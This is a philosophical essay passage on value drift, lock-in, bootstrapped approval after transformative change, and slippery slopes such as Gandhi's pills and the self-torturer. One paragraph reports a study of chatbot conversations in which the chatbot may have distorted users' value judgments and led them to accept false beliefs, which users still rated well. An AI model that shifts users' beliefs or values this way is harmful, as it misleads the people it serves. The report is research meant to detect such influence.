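Majority voting doesn't always settle what a group wants, either. Suppose humanity at stage 0 consists of three equal groups choosing among staying as they are, enhancing themselves moderately, and uploading.

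| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stay | Enhance | Upload |
| B | Enhance | Upload | Stay |
| C | Upload | Stay | Enhance |

Groups A and C prefer staying to enhancing, A and B prefer enhancing to uploading, and B and C prefer uploading to staying. Each option loses to another by two groups to one, so the majority has no best option to protect. An agent with a utility function can work out what it would lose by changing its goals, but no utility function represents the majority preferences of these three groups. Judging by the initial values can still give a clear answer where nearly everyone agrees. For example, hardly anyone in any group would want Bostrom's world without consciousness. But it may give no clear answer on the more moderate changes that people are likely to face first.

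The people who decide on a transformation may also not be the ones transformed. Gandhi refuses the pill for himself and lives with the result. When parents edit an embryo or a government fixes a constitution, the effects fall largely on others, and the decision-makers may die before anyone knows how it turned out. Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (2022), raises a related problem for the idea that we ought to create better successors to our species. The philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that parents should have the children with the best prospects. Rueda points out that if we extend this principle to the whole species, it is unclear who has the duty, because it would mainly fall on humanity itself. A duty to guard human values would have the same problem.

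Bostrom explains why people may not volunteer to guard humanity's values against drift. Millions of people might want there to be beings who enjoy friendship and music in the far future, but each knows that their contribution would make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else. We therefore can't use the goal-preservation argument to predict what humanity will do, because everyone might regret a change that nobody had enough reason to prevent. If someone does act for the whole species, it will probably be whoever has the most power, and MacAskill thinks that people likely to become global dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic.

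Later generations are also different people, with claims of their own. It was arguable whether Parfit's young Russian and the older landowner were the same person, but people born centuries apart certainly are not. A person may have some authority over her own future life, but that doesn't give a generation authority over its descendants. Thomas Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living. He argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right" (quoted in MacAskill, *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought, 2025).

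The claims of later people don't all count against guarding values. Parents influence their children's values, and we would think badly of parents who didn't mind whether a child grew up cruel. People who tried to prevent Bostrom's future of endless drudgery would be acting for the sake of those who might have to live in it, as well as for their own values. But the claims of later people do seem to rule out making them unable to reconsider their values. Genetic engineering that made disagreement impossible would do that, while a school that teaches kindness leaves its pupils free to question the lesson.

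### Guarding without lock-in

Bostrom rejects trying to stop agents with unwelcome values from ever arising. Learning, enhancement and new combinations of mental modules could all produce such agents unexpectedly, so prevention might require banning most experiments and social change, leaving what he calls a "fossilized world". He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidize beings who keep the capacities we value, so that they can compete. But any country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so he thinks it would require a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a democratic world government, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. A singleton could allow experiments because it could still step in later if one went badly.

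MacAskill also wants some central limits on competition, and he acknowledges what he calls a lock-in paradox, in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. In the passages that Overcoming Bias quotes, he recommends free speech, political experiments and perhaps limits on the population of any one country. He hopes for a "long reflection" of perhaps many centuries, in which people would be safe from catastrophe and could debate what a good society is before doing anything irreversible.

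Hanson replies that a power strong enough to run this period could also freeze its own values, and would probably make values converge faster than competition would. This objection seems strong, and MacAskill's own account of rulers who use ten years of power to win twenty more supports it.

In the second Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests several ways to keep choices open that need less central power. New laws and institutions could lapse after, say, twenty years unless people renewed them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. He also suggests delaying large-scale space settlement, since whoever claims distant star systems first may be able to hold them indefinitely.

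These measures protect people against decisions they come to regret. They offer little protection against drift, because the people who vote on renewal will already have the changed values. People at stage 2 of the example wouldn't want to go back, so they would renew whatever had brought them there.

A choice would be more fully reversible if some people stayed at stage 0 while others went on. Those who stayed could still object by the original values, and others could return to their way of life. Hanson says that splitting the world into small, insular groups would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. Such communities would also have to survive beside neighbours who grew faster and worked harder, and the rest of the world might need some of the central power he distrusts to protect them.

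## Whether approval after the change justifies the change

Suppose some people stay at stage 0 while others go on. Those who went on can argue that they have lived both ways and the others have lived only one. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill similarly held that the better of two pleasures is the one that almost everyone prefers after experiencing both. Someone who learned to read late in life knows what it is like to live with and without books, while someone who never learned can only guess, so we would normally trust the late learner's judgment.

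People are also bad at foreseeing what they will come to value. Blackford points out that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes we now welcome, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war. He also mentions the philosopher Jonathan Glover's suggestion that human intelligence may one day reach the limit of what it can understand about the universe, and that our descendants might be thankful if we had raised it in time. On this view, people who judge a change afterward have the most experience, and fear of it beforehand is often just ignorance.

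The objection is that people who approve after the change are judging by values it gave them. Such approval is *bootstrapped endorsement*. Anyone who changes people's values also turns them into judges who will approve of the change, so their approval may not be evidence that it was good.

### The converts in "Invasion of the Body Snatchers"

In the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens take over people while they sleep. The converts lose love, ambition, desire and faith. They remember their old lives and think life is much better without the disappointments those feelings brought, so they set about converting their friends. Yet few viewers conclude that the remaining humans should join them. Agar (2018), in *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, argues that we shouldn't welcome the conversion even if we are convinced that we would have very positive experiences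 as pod aliens.

Agar calls a change like this transformative. McBain (2014), reviewing Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement*, explains that many such changes are "rationally irreversible", because a person who has gone through one may no longer be able to see that it was a mistake. Some are for the better, such as growing up, and some are for the worse. Since the person may be glad in either case, we can't tell from gladness alone whether the change was for the better.

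In the five-stage example too, whether the chain stops at stage 1 or at stage 4, the people there score every earlier stage below their own life and are glad they left. Since people approve in hindsight wherever the chain stops, their approval can't help anyone at stage 0 decide where to stop. It is also unclear which stage should count as final, because people at stage 4 might be willing to go on to stage 5.

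That follows from the rule chosen for the scores. Under a different rule, people at stage 3 could have looked back and preferred stage 1, and their judgment would then have been informative.

### Why being glad later is sometimes a reason

People often rely, and often sensibly, on predictions of their own later approval. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She knows that if she works, she will be glad the next day, so she concludes that she should work, which looks like good reasoning. She then imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can predict that she would love the child and be glad it existed, but she should still wait until she is older. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too, so the same reasoning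 would support both choices.

Harman traces the fault to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if someone reasonably expects to have a certain reasonable preference later, and to be no worse then at knowing or evaluating things, she should have that preference now. The equivalent principle for beliefs is more plausible. If a doctor who has seen your test results thinks you are healthy, you should probably think so too, and your better-informed future self is like that doctor. Beliefs should always match the truth, which doesn't change while you wait for the results. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because it depends partly on things like whom you love. The mother's love for her child gives her a reason that the girl of fourteen, who has no child yet, doesn't have.

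On this account the mother isn't deceiving herself. She may accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that contains her child. Similarly, it might be reasonable for the uploads to refuse to go back and for the people at stage 0 to refuse to go forward. We can also be glad of the history our births depended on, including its wars, without thinking that the people who started those wars chose well.

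The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that Harman had shown only that the principle fails when love is involved. She replies that once we know the general principle is false, we have no reason to believe it holds in other cases. Her army example is a better answer, because it involves no loved one. Someone who likes to challenge authority and doesn't mind being called lazy knows that joining the reserves will make her tough and respectful, and that she will then value those traits. Harman thinks this future approval is also a bad reason to join, though she admits that the flaw is less obvious. Uploading resembles joining the army more than it resembles having a child, so her argument is less secure in the case that matters here.

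She still thinks being glad later is usually a reason to believe a choice is right. It isn't one if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Adults deaf since birth, for instance, may be glad that nobody gave them hearing implants as babies, since they can't identify with the very different people they would have become. Uploads would presumably feel the same about the people they might have been with bodies.

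Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doubts Harman's view that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, and prefers an example where hardly anyone would defend the decision. An old clown from the Fratellini family, whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, blessed his father for it on television. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but he was still wrong to break his son's legs. Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only the attitudes that would follow from one course of action. If the father had left his son's legs intact, the son would probably have been glad of that too. Later attitudes can help to justify a decision, but only if we consider every relevant future.

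Comparing futures settles some cases. Harman considers a principle on which someone should act if she would be glad she did and would regret not acting. In the five-stage example, people who stay at stage 0 give life at stage 1 a score of +5, and people who move there give stage 0 a score of −9, so both groups favour the move. The same is true of going directly from stage 0 to stage 2 or stage 3. But people who stay at stage 0 give stage 4 a score of −4, and people at stage 4 give stage 0 a score of −60. Each group is glad of its own choice, so the principle doesn't settle whether to move to stage 4, which is the change people most want to judge.

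Harman also has a case against letting the stronger preference decide. Mary has four children and only just makes ends meet. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, and she knows she shouldn't have one. If she did, she would be intensely glad of the child, but if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad of having been prudent. Love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, but that doesn't make it a better guide to whether to have the child.

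### Nudges that change what people want

A government that relied on later approval could change its citizens' values and then point to their satisfaction. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed relying on something close to this to judge nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. For example, a cafeteria might list the healthy dishes first. Their test is whether the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes an objection that L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself raised.

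He imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. Beforehand, he scores life without a child at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If he adopts, he will score being a parent at 128 and being child-free at only 4. Suppose the government nudges him into adopting. He will be delighted with the result, so the nudge passes the test. But nudges are supposed to help people achieve ends they already have, and here the government pushed him towards an end he didn't have, knowing that his ends would change. Thaler and Sunstein ask for the judgment people would make with full information, time to reflect and no irrational bias. These conditions don't solve the problem, because the new parent approves of the nudge as a result of his changed values, not because he is confused.

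We could accept the nudge only if people approve of it both before and after. Pettigrew shows that this can also go wrong. In his second case, he initially values life as a parent at 128 and child-free life at 120. If he adopts, these scores fall to 12 and 8. He prefers being a parent both before and after, but he would have been better off living a life he valued at 120 than one he values at 12. This comparison assumes that the scores before and after are on the same scale. He therefore proposes a test that gives weight to the values of both his earlier and later selves.

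### Sour grapes

Some people may approve of their situation only because they can't escape it. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences* in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Uploads with no way back might lose interest in having bodies for the same reason, without realizing why.

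According to Harman, some philosophers explain deaf adults' satisfaction with being deaf as adaptation to what they can't change, and Elizabeth Barnes has criticized them for it. Harman agrees with those philosophers that this satisfaction doesn't show that being deaf is as good as hearing, but she doesn't think the deaf adults are making a mistake. Her explanation causes more trouble for the final standpoint than Elster's does. If adaptation were the only problem, we could discount the approval of anyone who had been trapped and trust the rest. But if reasonable people can also be glad of a change that wasn't for the best, we can't simply trust the rest either.

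### Which self has authority

Agar concludes that people considering a transformative change should give priority to the attitudes they have beforehand. Growing up is an awkward case for this rule, because parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however good the child's reasons sound, when they expect the adult the child becomes to reject the choice. Agar (2014) explains in a letter to the philosopher John Danaher that adults have rational capacities that children lack, and that most children want to grow up. By contrast, an adult who doesn't expect to undergo radical enhancement can refuse to defer to an enhanced judge who would think her love for her husband or her passion for Jane Austen worthless. Agar doesn't think posthumans would be inferior. He doesn't think chimpanzees are objectively inferior either, but his values make it wrong for him to become a chimpanzee.

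When Danaher asked whether the change could be gradual, Agar replied that sudden dementia is frightening, but that we should still try to prevent gradual dementia.

The appeal to capacities can't be the whole explanation, because the enhanced judge would have greater capacities than we do. In his account, the child differs from the adult in wanting to change, so his argument relies on the initial standpoint. But that standpoint can protect bad values, as it would have protected the Roman senator's approval of slavery. The senator could have said that someone had snatched the minds of the descendants who condemned it.

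Defenders of enhancement can also try to show that later approval wouldn't be bootstrapped. *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (Vaccari 2019) quotes Bostrom's view that if we examine our values carefully, we will find some that we could fully realize only with posthuman capacities. Someone who wants to understand the universe, for example, already has a reason to want a better mind. Blackford adds that people in many societies may naturally chafe at human limits, and that human values don't necessarily include the value of remaining human. If so, the uploads might approve of their lives for reasons that people at stage 0 already had.

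This is a good reply to Agar, but it doesn't support the final standpoint, because the original values provide the justification. It also works only for later values that grew out of earlier ones. A love of understanding might last from stage 0 to stage 4, but if the uploads have stopped caring about physical closeness, nothing in the original values recommends that loss. Vaccari objects that posthuman life is too obscure to give anyone a reason for pursuing it. This seems too strong, since people choose parenthood without knowing much about what it will be like. But it becomes harder to know what we are choosing the further we look along the chain.

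### How much approval should change our minds

Even if later approval doesn't justify a change by itself, it might be evidence that the change was good. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, shows how strong that evidence is. Here "good" has to mean something other than "approved of afterwards", or the calculation would assume that the values held after the change are the right ones to judge it by. It could mean, for example, that the change makes life better in ways that people would recognize both before and after it.

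Suppose we start out 50% confident that a change is good. People afterwards approve of 95% of good changes, but they also approve of 90% of bad ones, because their values shift either way. If we learn that they approve, the probability that the change was good is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51%

Their approval is almost no evidence that the change was good. If bad changes won approval in only 20% of cases, the same calculation would give a probability of 0.475 / 0.575, or about 83%. The table adds two other cases and gives the probabilities if people disapprove. All the rates are invented.

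| Approval if the change is good | Approval if it is bad | Chance it was good, given approval | Chance it was good, given disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | cannot arise |

The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely people are to approve of the change if it is good than if it is bad, so a high approval rate alone shows little. Suppose 30% of people approve of one change if it is good and 5% if it is bad, while nearly everyone approves of another change either way. Approval is then stronger evidence for the first change. The bottom row corresponds to the five-stage example, where people always approve of having left the earlier stages, so their approval should not change our confidence.

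In the top row, disapproval is much more informative than approval. It lowers the probability to 33%, while approval raises it by barely a percentage point. If a change tends to make people like it, we should pay particular attention to anyone who still regrets it.

Asking more people wouldn't help much. Ten independent approvals at the rates in the top row would raise the probability to about 63%. But if the same alteration gave all the uploads the same values, their verdicts wouldn't be independent, and a million of them might be hardly better evidence than one.

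### What would make approval more informative

People's approval of a change is better evidence that the change was good if they are unlikely to approve of bad changes. How often people approve of bad changes is hard to measure, because the people whose values have changed most successfully may be the hardest to identify. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, faced this problem when studying conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used AI models to look for conversations that might distort a user's value judgments, for example because the user repeatedly asked whether a partner was abusive and accepted whatever the chatbot answered. Among more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, those with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a higher share of positive ratings than average.

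When there were signs that distortion had actually happened, the ratings were above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had made value judgments or taken actions that weren't true to their own values. The low ratings are weak evidence that people notice and object when someone tampers with their values, because the researchers often recognized these cases by the regret that users expressed. A user who had taken on the chatbot's values and was happy with them would have shown no such sign. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no actual cases of distorted value judgments, but they warn that this doesn't mean there were none. The ratings also cover single conversations, while a lasting change of values would take much longer. The result for false beliefs is therefore more useful, since it shows people approving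 of an influence that had misled them.

Approval after the change would be more convincing if the person still had access to the old life. Mill's judges must have experienced both pleasures and still be capable of enjoying both. An upload who remembers hugging her children but can no longer want to hug anyone is a poor judge of what she has lost. If she still sometimes wanted to, and had a body to do it with, her preference for life as an upload would be more convincing.

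Approval after a change would also count for more if the person were free to go back. Elster suggested that if a person is free both to do what she wants and not to do it, then necessity can't have shaped her want. This would rule out sour grapes, but not the kind of conversion in the film. A convert might be free to become human again but not want to. Similarly, a town that has stopped caring about books won't rebuild its library, even if it can.

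The most informative test would be for some people to recover their old concerns temporarily while keeping their memories of the change. Harman imagines a drug that makes her choose terribly and feel happy about every choice. Her opinion while she is on the drug is worthless, but we would take it seriously if she still recommended the drug after it wore off. Similarly, if people returned from stage 1 to stage 0 and then asked to go forward again, they would be approving of stage 1 by their original values, with experience of both lives. Those who returned from stage 4 would advise the others against following them, because people with stage 0 values score stage 4 at −4.

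People who went back to stage 0 would be changing their values again, so they might simply approve of wherever they had ended up. Someone who wanted to stay there would therefore be weaker evidence than someone who wanted to leave again. The test also has to come early. People could stop taking a treatment that slows ageing and see whether they missed it, but someone who had lived for decades as an upload might have no body to return to, and it is unclear what restoring her old concerns would mean after so long.

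## Steps each approved that lead to an outcome the original would reject

People's approval after a change counts for little if the change produced it. The stepwise standpoint seems to avoid this problem, because people at each stage judge the next move before they make it. In the five-stage example, they approve of every move, but this does not show that the people at stage 0 have, in effect, agreed to stage 4.

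Approval of each step doesn't imply that the original would approve of the outcome. We expect one person's preferences to be *transitive*, meaning that if she prefers B to A and C to B, she also prefers C to A. But if Ann prefers B to A and Bob prefers C to B, we can't infer whether Ann prefers C to A. People at different stages are like Ann and Bob, even if they are one person at different ages. Those at stage 3 do judge the move to stage 4 in advance, but with values that three earlier moves have given them, so from the perspective of stage 0 their approval is bootstrapped.

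### Gandhi and the weaker pills

Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines someone offering him $1 million to take a weaker pill, which would cut his reluctance to murder by only 1%. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be very much a pacifist and could give the money to a charity that saves lives. He then gets the same offer again.

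Gandhi might decide beforehand to take five pills for $5 million, because 95% of his pacifism might be the lowest level at which he could be sure of still acting on it. But it is 95%-Gandhi who decides whether to take the sixth pill. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, though he cares slightly less about pacifism than the original did. He thinks it would be no disaster to be 90% as reluctant to kill as the original, who now seems a little self-righteous to him.

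Suppose someone offers Gandhi $1 million for each pill he takes, and each pill removes one percentage point of his original reluctance to kill. At every stage he is comfortable losing another five points, but no more. He sets a sensible limit of five pills, and the man who reaches it sets a new one. After twenty rounds, he has $100 million and no reluctance to kill anyone. Refusing even the first pill would prevent this, but it also seems excessive, since after one pill he would behave almost exactly as before and be a million dollars richer.

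### Where the loss goes

d(U,V) is the loss when an agent with goal V replaces one with goal U. In the library example, it was one point for each of the two changes but ten for the direct change. A simpler example shows why the two smaller losses don't add up to ten. Three agents, with goals U0, U1 and U2, choose among options a, b and c.

| Option | Score under U0 | Score under U1 | Score under U2 |
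|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The U0-agent picks a, the U1-agent picks b and the U2-agent picks c. Replacing U0 with U1 loses 0.1 by U0's scores, and replacing U1 with U2 loses 0.1 by U1's scores. But replacing U0 with U2 loses 1 by U0's scores, the largest possible loss. The loss d therefore violates the triangle inequality, which would limit the loss from replacing U0 with U2 to 0.2.

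Going from b to c lowers the score by 0.9 under U0. But the agent deciding whether to make that change has goal U1 by then, and under U1 the score falls by only 0.1. If someone offered a bonus worth 0.2 for each change, both agents would accept, and an agent who still cared about U0 would have gained 0.4 and lost 1. Changing both of the 0.9s to 0.999 would cut the loss at each step to 0.001 under the deciding agent's goal, but the total loss under U0 would still be 1. A limit on how much people may lose at each step, by their own values at the time, therefore does not limit the total loss by the first person's values.

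The five-stage example has the same structure. By the values of stage 0, the four moves are worth +5, +1, −3 and −7. But people at stages 2 and 3 decide on the last two moves, and they score each at +5.

### An altruist who improves himself

Nobody bribes the man in the next example, and every change he makes is meant as a moral improvement. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, was criticizing a proposal by Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. Under this proposal, a powerful AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would have to work out what values people would reach by learning and reflecting in a specified way, which is called *extrapolation*. Armstrong doubts that he could trust even his own extrapolated values, because they might develop like this:

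1. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans, and also cares more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 finds sentience a vague and arbitrary test, and extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living things. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
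6. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be beauty in anything, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is appalled that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks. He sets out to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Armstrong thinks this is possible but not inevitable. He says he might trust the person he wants to be to do the right things, but not trust that person's wishes about who to become next, especially several stages on. The fact that Armstrong 7's values grew out of his own doesn't reassure him, since he suspects that torture could make him accept any values. He imagines the objection that Armstrong 7 lies at the end of the path he would want to follow, and replies that now he knows where the path leads, he had better change it. But he admits he doesn't know whether to give up becoming more altruistic, changing his own motives, or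 learning more, all of which sound good.

### Naming the first wrong step

One commenter imagines showing the seven steps to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The human isn't clever enough to answer and asks to be made a little cleverer. The AI agrees, and asks for a general rule for which ways of making people cleverer are safe.

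Other readers tried to find the mistake. One thought the first step was already wrong, since getting the first few right without knowing what you were doing would be a remarkable coincidence. Another thought only the last step was outright wrong. A third objected to step 5, because deciding to value all worthwhile things amounts to deciding to value whatever is valuable. Step 4 also looks weak, since a blurred line between sentient and non-sentient things doesn't make them equally sentient.

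These are fair criticisms of Armstrong's example, but the general problem doesn't depend on bad reasoning. Each Gandhi correctly works out what to do by his own values. In the five-stage chain, the move from stage 2 to stage 3 is the first wrong step by the values of stage 0. But the people who make that move score it at +5, just as those before and after them score theirs, so a rule couldn't identify it from how people at each stage judged the next one and would have to refer to stage 0.

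Another commenter replies that the original's judgment shouldn't count until he has gone through all the arguments. Armstrong 1 may find the final values absurd, but his own values may have even more absurd implications that he hasn't noticed. The commenter agrees that this particular sequence is ridiculous, but says we should judge that from the reasoning at each step, not from where it ends. Someone else compares this to a white man in the eighteenth century who refused rights to black people because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. The man may have been right about where the reasons led, but he should have followed them.

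This is a serious reply, and it applies to the Roman senator too. But "going through the arguments" can mean two things. Armstrong 1 might hear every argument and weigh it by his existing values, in which case his verdict afterwards deserves respect. Or he might have his motives altered at each stage and hear the next argument as a different person. Armstrong 2 *makes himself* perfectly altruistic, so he is no longer just Armstrong 1 with more information. If the arguments are good enough without the alterations, Armstrong 1 can hear them before he changes anything. One commenter suggested simulating a debate between the first Armstrong and the last to see whether the first is convinced. Another asked whether hypnosis would be allowed, since the society of stage 7 might consider it a polite way to talk to lesser beings.

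### Stopping when nobody wants to go on

A natural rule for ending extrapolation is to stop once the person no longer wants to change. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong applies this to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting moral principles and particular judgments until they fit together. People using it stop when their morality is consistent and they feel no urge to alter it. They therefore use the morality being tested to decide when to stop, and an error in how they set up the process could make them stop in the wrong place.

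*Values determined by "stopping" properties* calls such stopping rules local because they consider only the final situation, not the starting point or the journey. Armstrong gives two examples of people who would pass. Lotus-eaters have pursued pleasure into a stupor they don't want to wake from. "Mindless outsourcers" are uploads that, as in Bostrom's scenario, have replaced so many of their own abilities with hired ones that nobody is left to want anything. Armstrong's complaint is that a local rule would approve either future. One commenter objected that stability isn't what makes these futures bad, since a future that alternated between them forever would be no better. That is true, but it doesn't answer Armstrong's complaint.

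Armstrong uses a game to show how far a process with a local rule can move from its starting point. Two players each name a number up to 1,000,000. The player with the higher number receives that many euros, and the player with the strictly lower number receives "that much plus two". He says that greedy, short-sighted players will take turns undercutting each other until one stands at 1 and the other at 0. These payoffs don't produce that result, because the player at 1, who receives one euro, could go back up to 1,000,000, still have the higher number, and collect a million.

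*Nash equilibriums can be arbitrarily bad* describes a game in which two players each name an amount from £0 to £1,000,000. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named the higher one pays the other 2p. If your opponent names £500, you get £500 by matching it and £499.98 by naming anything higher. Your best choice is £499.99, which gets you £500.01. If both players start at a million pounds and take turns undercutting each other by a penny, every move leaves the mover better off than he was just before it. After about a hundred million moves they both reach zero, where neither can gain by moving, and each gets nothing instead of a million pounds.

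The players' values stay the same throughout, and competition causes the damage. So the game is evidence that a weak pull and a local stopping rule can together carry a process across its whole range, but not that moral reflection behaves this way. The size of the change also depends on every move going in the same direction. If each of a hundred million one-penny moves had been equally likely to go up or down, the amount would typically have shifted by only about £100. Armstrong is right that a process with a local rule *can* end anywhere. It is likely to end far from where it started if something keeps pushing it in one direction, as competition does, or as a standing wish to be "more altruistic" might.

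### The self-torturer

Steps that each look reasonable can lead to disaster even if nobody's values change. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the difference between neighbouring settings is too small to feel. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Each week he may also try other settings before the dial goes back to where it was, so he knows what lies ahead. He prefers every setting to the one below it, since it feels the same and pays more. But at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would gladly return the $10 million to be rid of the device.

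The self-torturer's preferences are stable but not transitive, and philosophers disagree about where he goes wrong. White's *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015) gives the most common answer, which is that he should plan at the start to stop at, say, 300, and then keep to the plan. White objects that someone who drifted to 1,000 without ever making a plan would also have acted irrationally. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman compare a comfortable life to a good book, which takes many hours of typing to write, though no particular hour is essential. On their view, the whole pattern of choices is irrational even if no single choice is. White himself thinks the man should be guided by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted one.

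Unlike Gandhi, the self-torturer comes to agree with his original self. At setting 1,000, he too thinks the whole thing was a mistake. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses this kind of agreement to explain why people should stick to their plans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes his view, a rational planner generally avoids changing a plan in ways she will later regret. That gives the self-torturer a reason to stop at 300, but it gives 95%-Gandhi no reason to stop at five pills, because the murderer he will become won't regret the sixth. White's answer doesn't help much either, because people at stage 2 can accept that stopping there was a reasonable plan for people at stage 0 and still ask why it should bind them now that they want other things.

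The encyclopedia article largely sets such cases aside. It says that if someone has changed so much that she has no lasting concerns, inconsistent choices over time may be inevitable. Gradual changes of value are an intermediate case, because each stage shares many concerns with its neighbours but few with distant ones.

### Slippery slopes in law

Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will make one you oppose. Gun owners may think registration harmless in itself, for example, but fear that it will lead to confiscation. In an *attitude-altering* slope, the first decision makes the second more likely by changing people's minds about it.

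In one of Volokh's examples, the US Supreme Court ruled that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. Some twenty years later, Congress considered letting the government track email addresses and web pages in a similar way. People debated how closely the internet resembled the telephone, but few argued that the telephone ruling had been wrong. Volokh thinks they were inferring what should be legal from what already was, and that this is often sensible. For example, most people have no time to study peyote, so they may reasonably take the ban on it as a sign that it is dangerous. He expects such slippery slopes to be more common on complicated questions, where people have no firm views and trust the legal system.

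The first step can also make the next one look less extreme. Reason's *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects, Plus …* describes an experiment in which people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-range one split evenly. When the researchers added an expensive model, people favoured the mid-range camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a total handgun ban may look extreme compared with no ban, but moderate once small handguns are illegal and someone has proposed banning rifles.

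Many of these are changes of belief that better information could reverse. A voter who learned that peyote was harmless might stop supporting the ban. Volokh also thinks slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time, and always preferred options closer to their ideal. Gandhi's slope doesn't depend on any such failing, and telling 50%-Gandhi more about murder wouldn't restore his horror of it.

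Volokh's definition concerns what others will do. In a footnote to the published article, he mentions but sets aside the problem of people who fear that they themselves will come to support what they now oppose, like a smoker trying to quit who keeps no cigarettes in the house. A change in humanity's values over many generations raises both problems, since people today may worry about what they will want in thirty years, and other people will be making the decisions in three hundred.

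### What foresight can do

If people in the five-stage example look only one step ahead, they end up at stage 4. Now suppose people at every stage can predict exactly what people at later stages will do. People at stage 3 will move to stage 4, which they score at +5. People at stage 2 know that moving will therefore lead to stage 4, which they score at +6, so they move too. People at stage 1 score stage 4 at +3 and also move. But people at stage 0 score it at −4, so they refuse the first step. They avoid stage 4 but also give up stage 2, which they would have liked best.

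How well foresight works depends on the length of the chain. People will take a step if it leads them to stop at most three stages ahead, and refuse if it would carry them four. Extending the chain with the same scoring rule gives the following results.

| Last stage in the chain | Stage where people stop | Score given by people at stage 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | +5 |
| 6 | 2 | +6 |
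| 7 | 3 | +3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

If stage 6 is the last, people stop at stage 2, which happens to be exactly where people at stage 0 would like to stop. They stop because they don't want to end up at stage 6, not out of respect for what people at stage 0 wanted. If there are eight stages ahead, people at stage 0 refuse to move at all, because they would end up at stage 4, where people would stop. In practice nobody could know how long such a chain was, so nobody at stage 0 could know whether the first step was safe.

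### Fences

Alexander proposes that Gandhi make a binding commitment to stop at a chosen point, which Alexander calls a *Schelling fence*. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied points that people settle on because they stand out. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could leave his most valued possessions with a friend, with orders to destroy them if he takes a sixth. In the five-stage example, people at stage 0 who could commit to stopping at stage 2 would get the life they score at +6 instead of staying where they are.

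Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for the loss that occurs when people reject a good first step because they fear the later ones. He suggests that constitutional rights can help by blocking those later steps. Voters who know that the courts will protect their right to own guns can accept registration with less fear of confiscation, so a right that seems only to obstruct regulation can make modest regulation easier to agree on.

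A fence has to stop people who want to cross it. People at stage 2 score stage 4 at +6, so they will stop only if the penalty for crossing outweighs that gain by their own values. 95%-Gandhi would like to swear his own oath, with the limit at 90%. The friend's threat works only if Gandhi still wants his possessions, so he should choose ones he will still care about as his pacifism fades. The friend also has to be willing to destroy them on the orders of a man who, in a sense, no longer exists. This is much the same position as that of the wife of Parfit's Russian.

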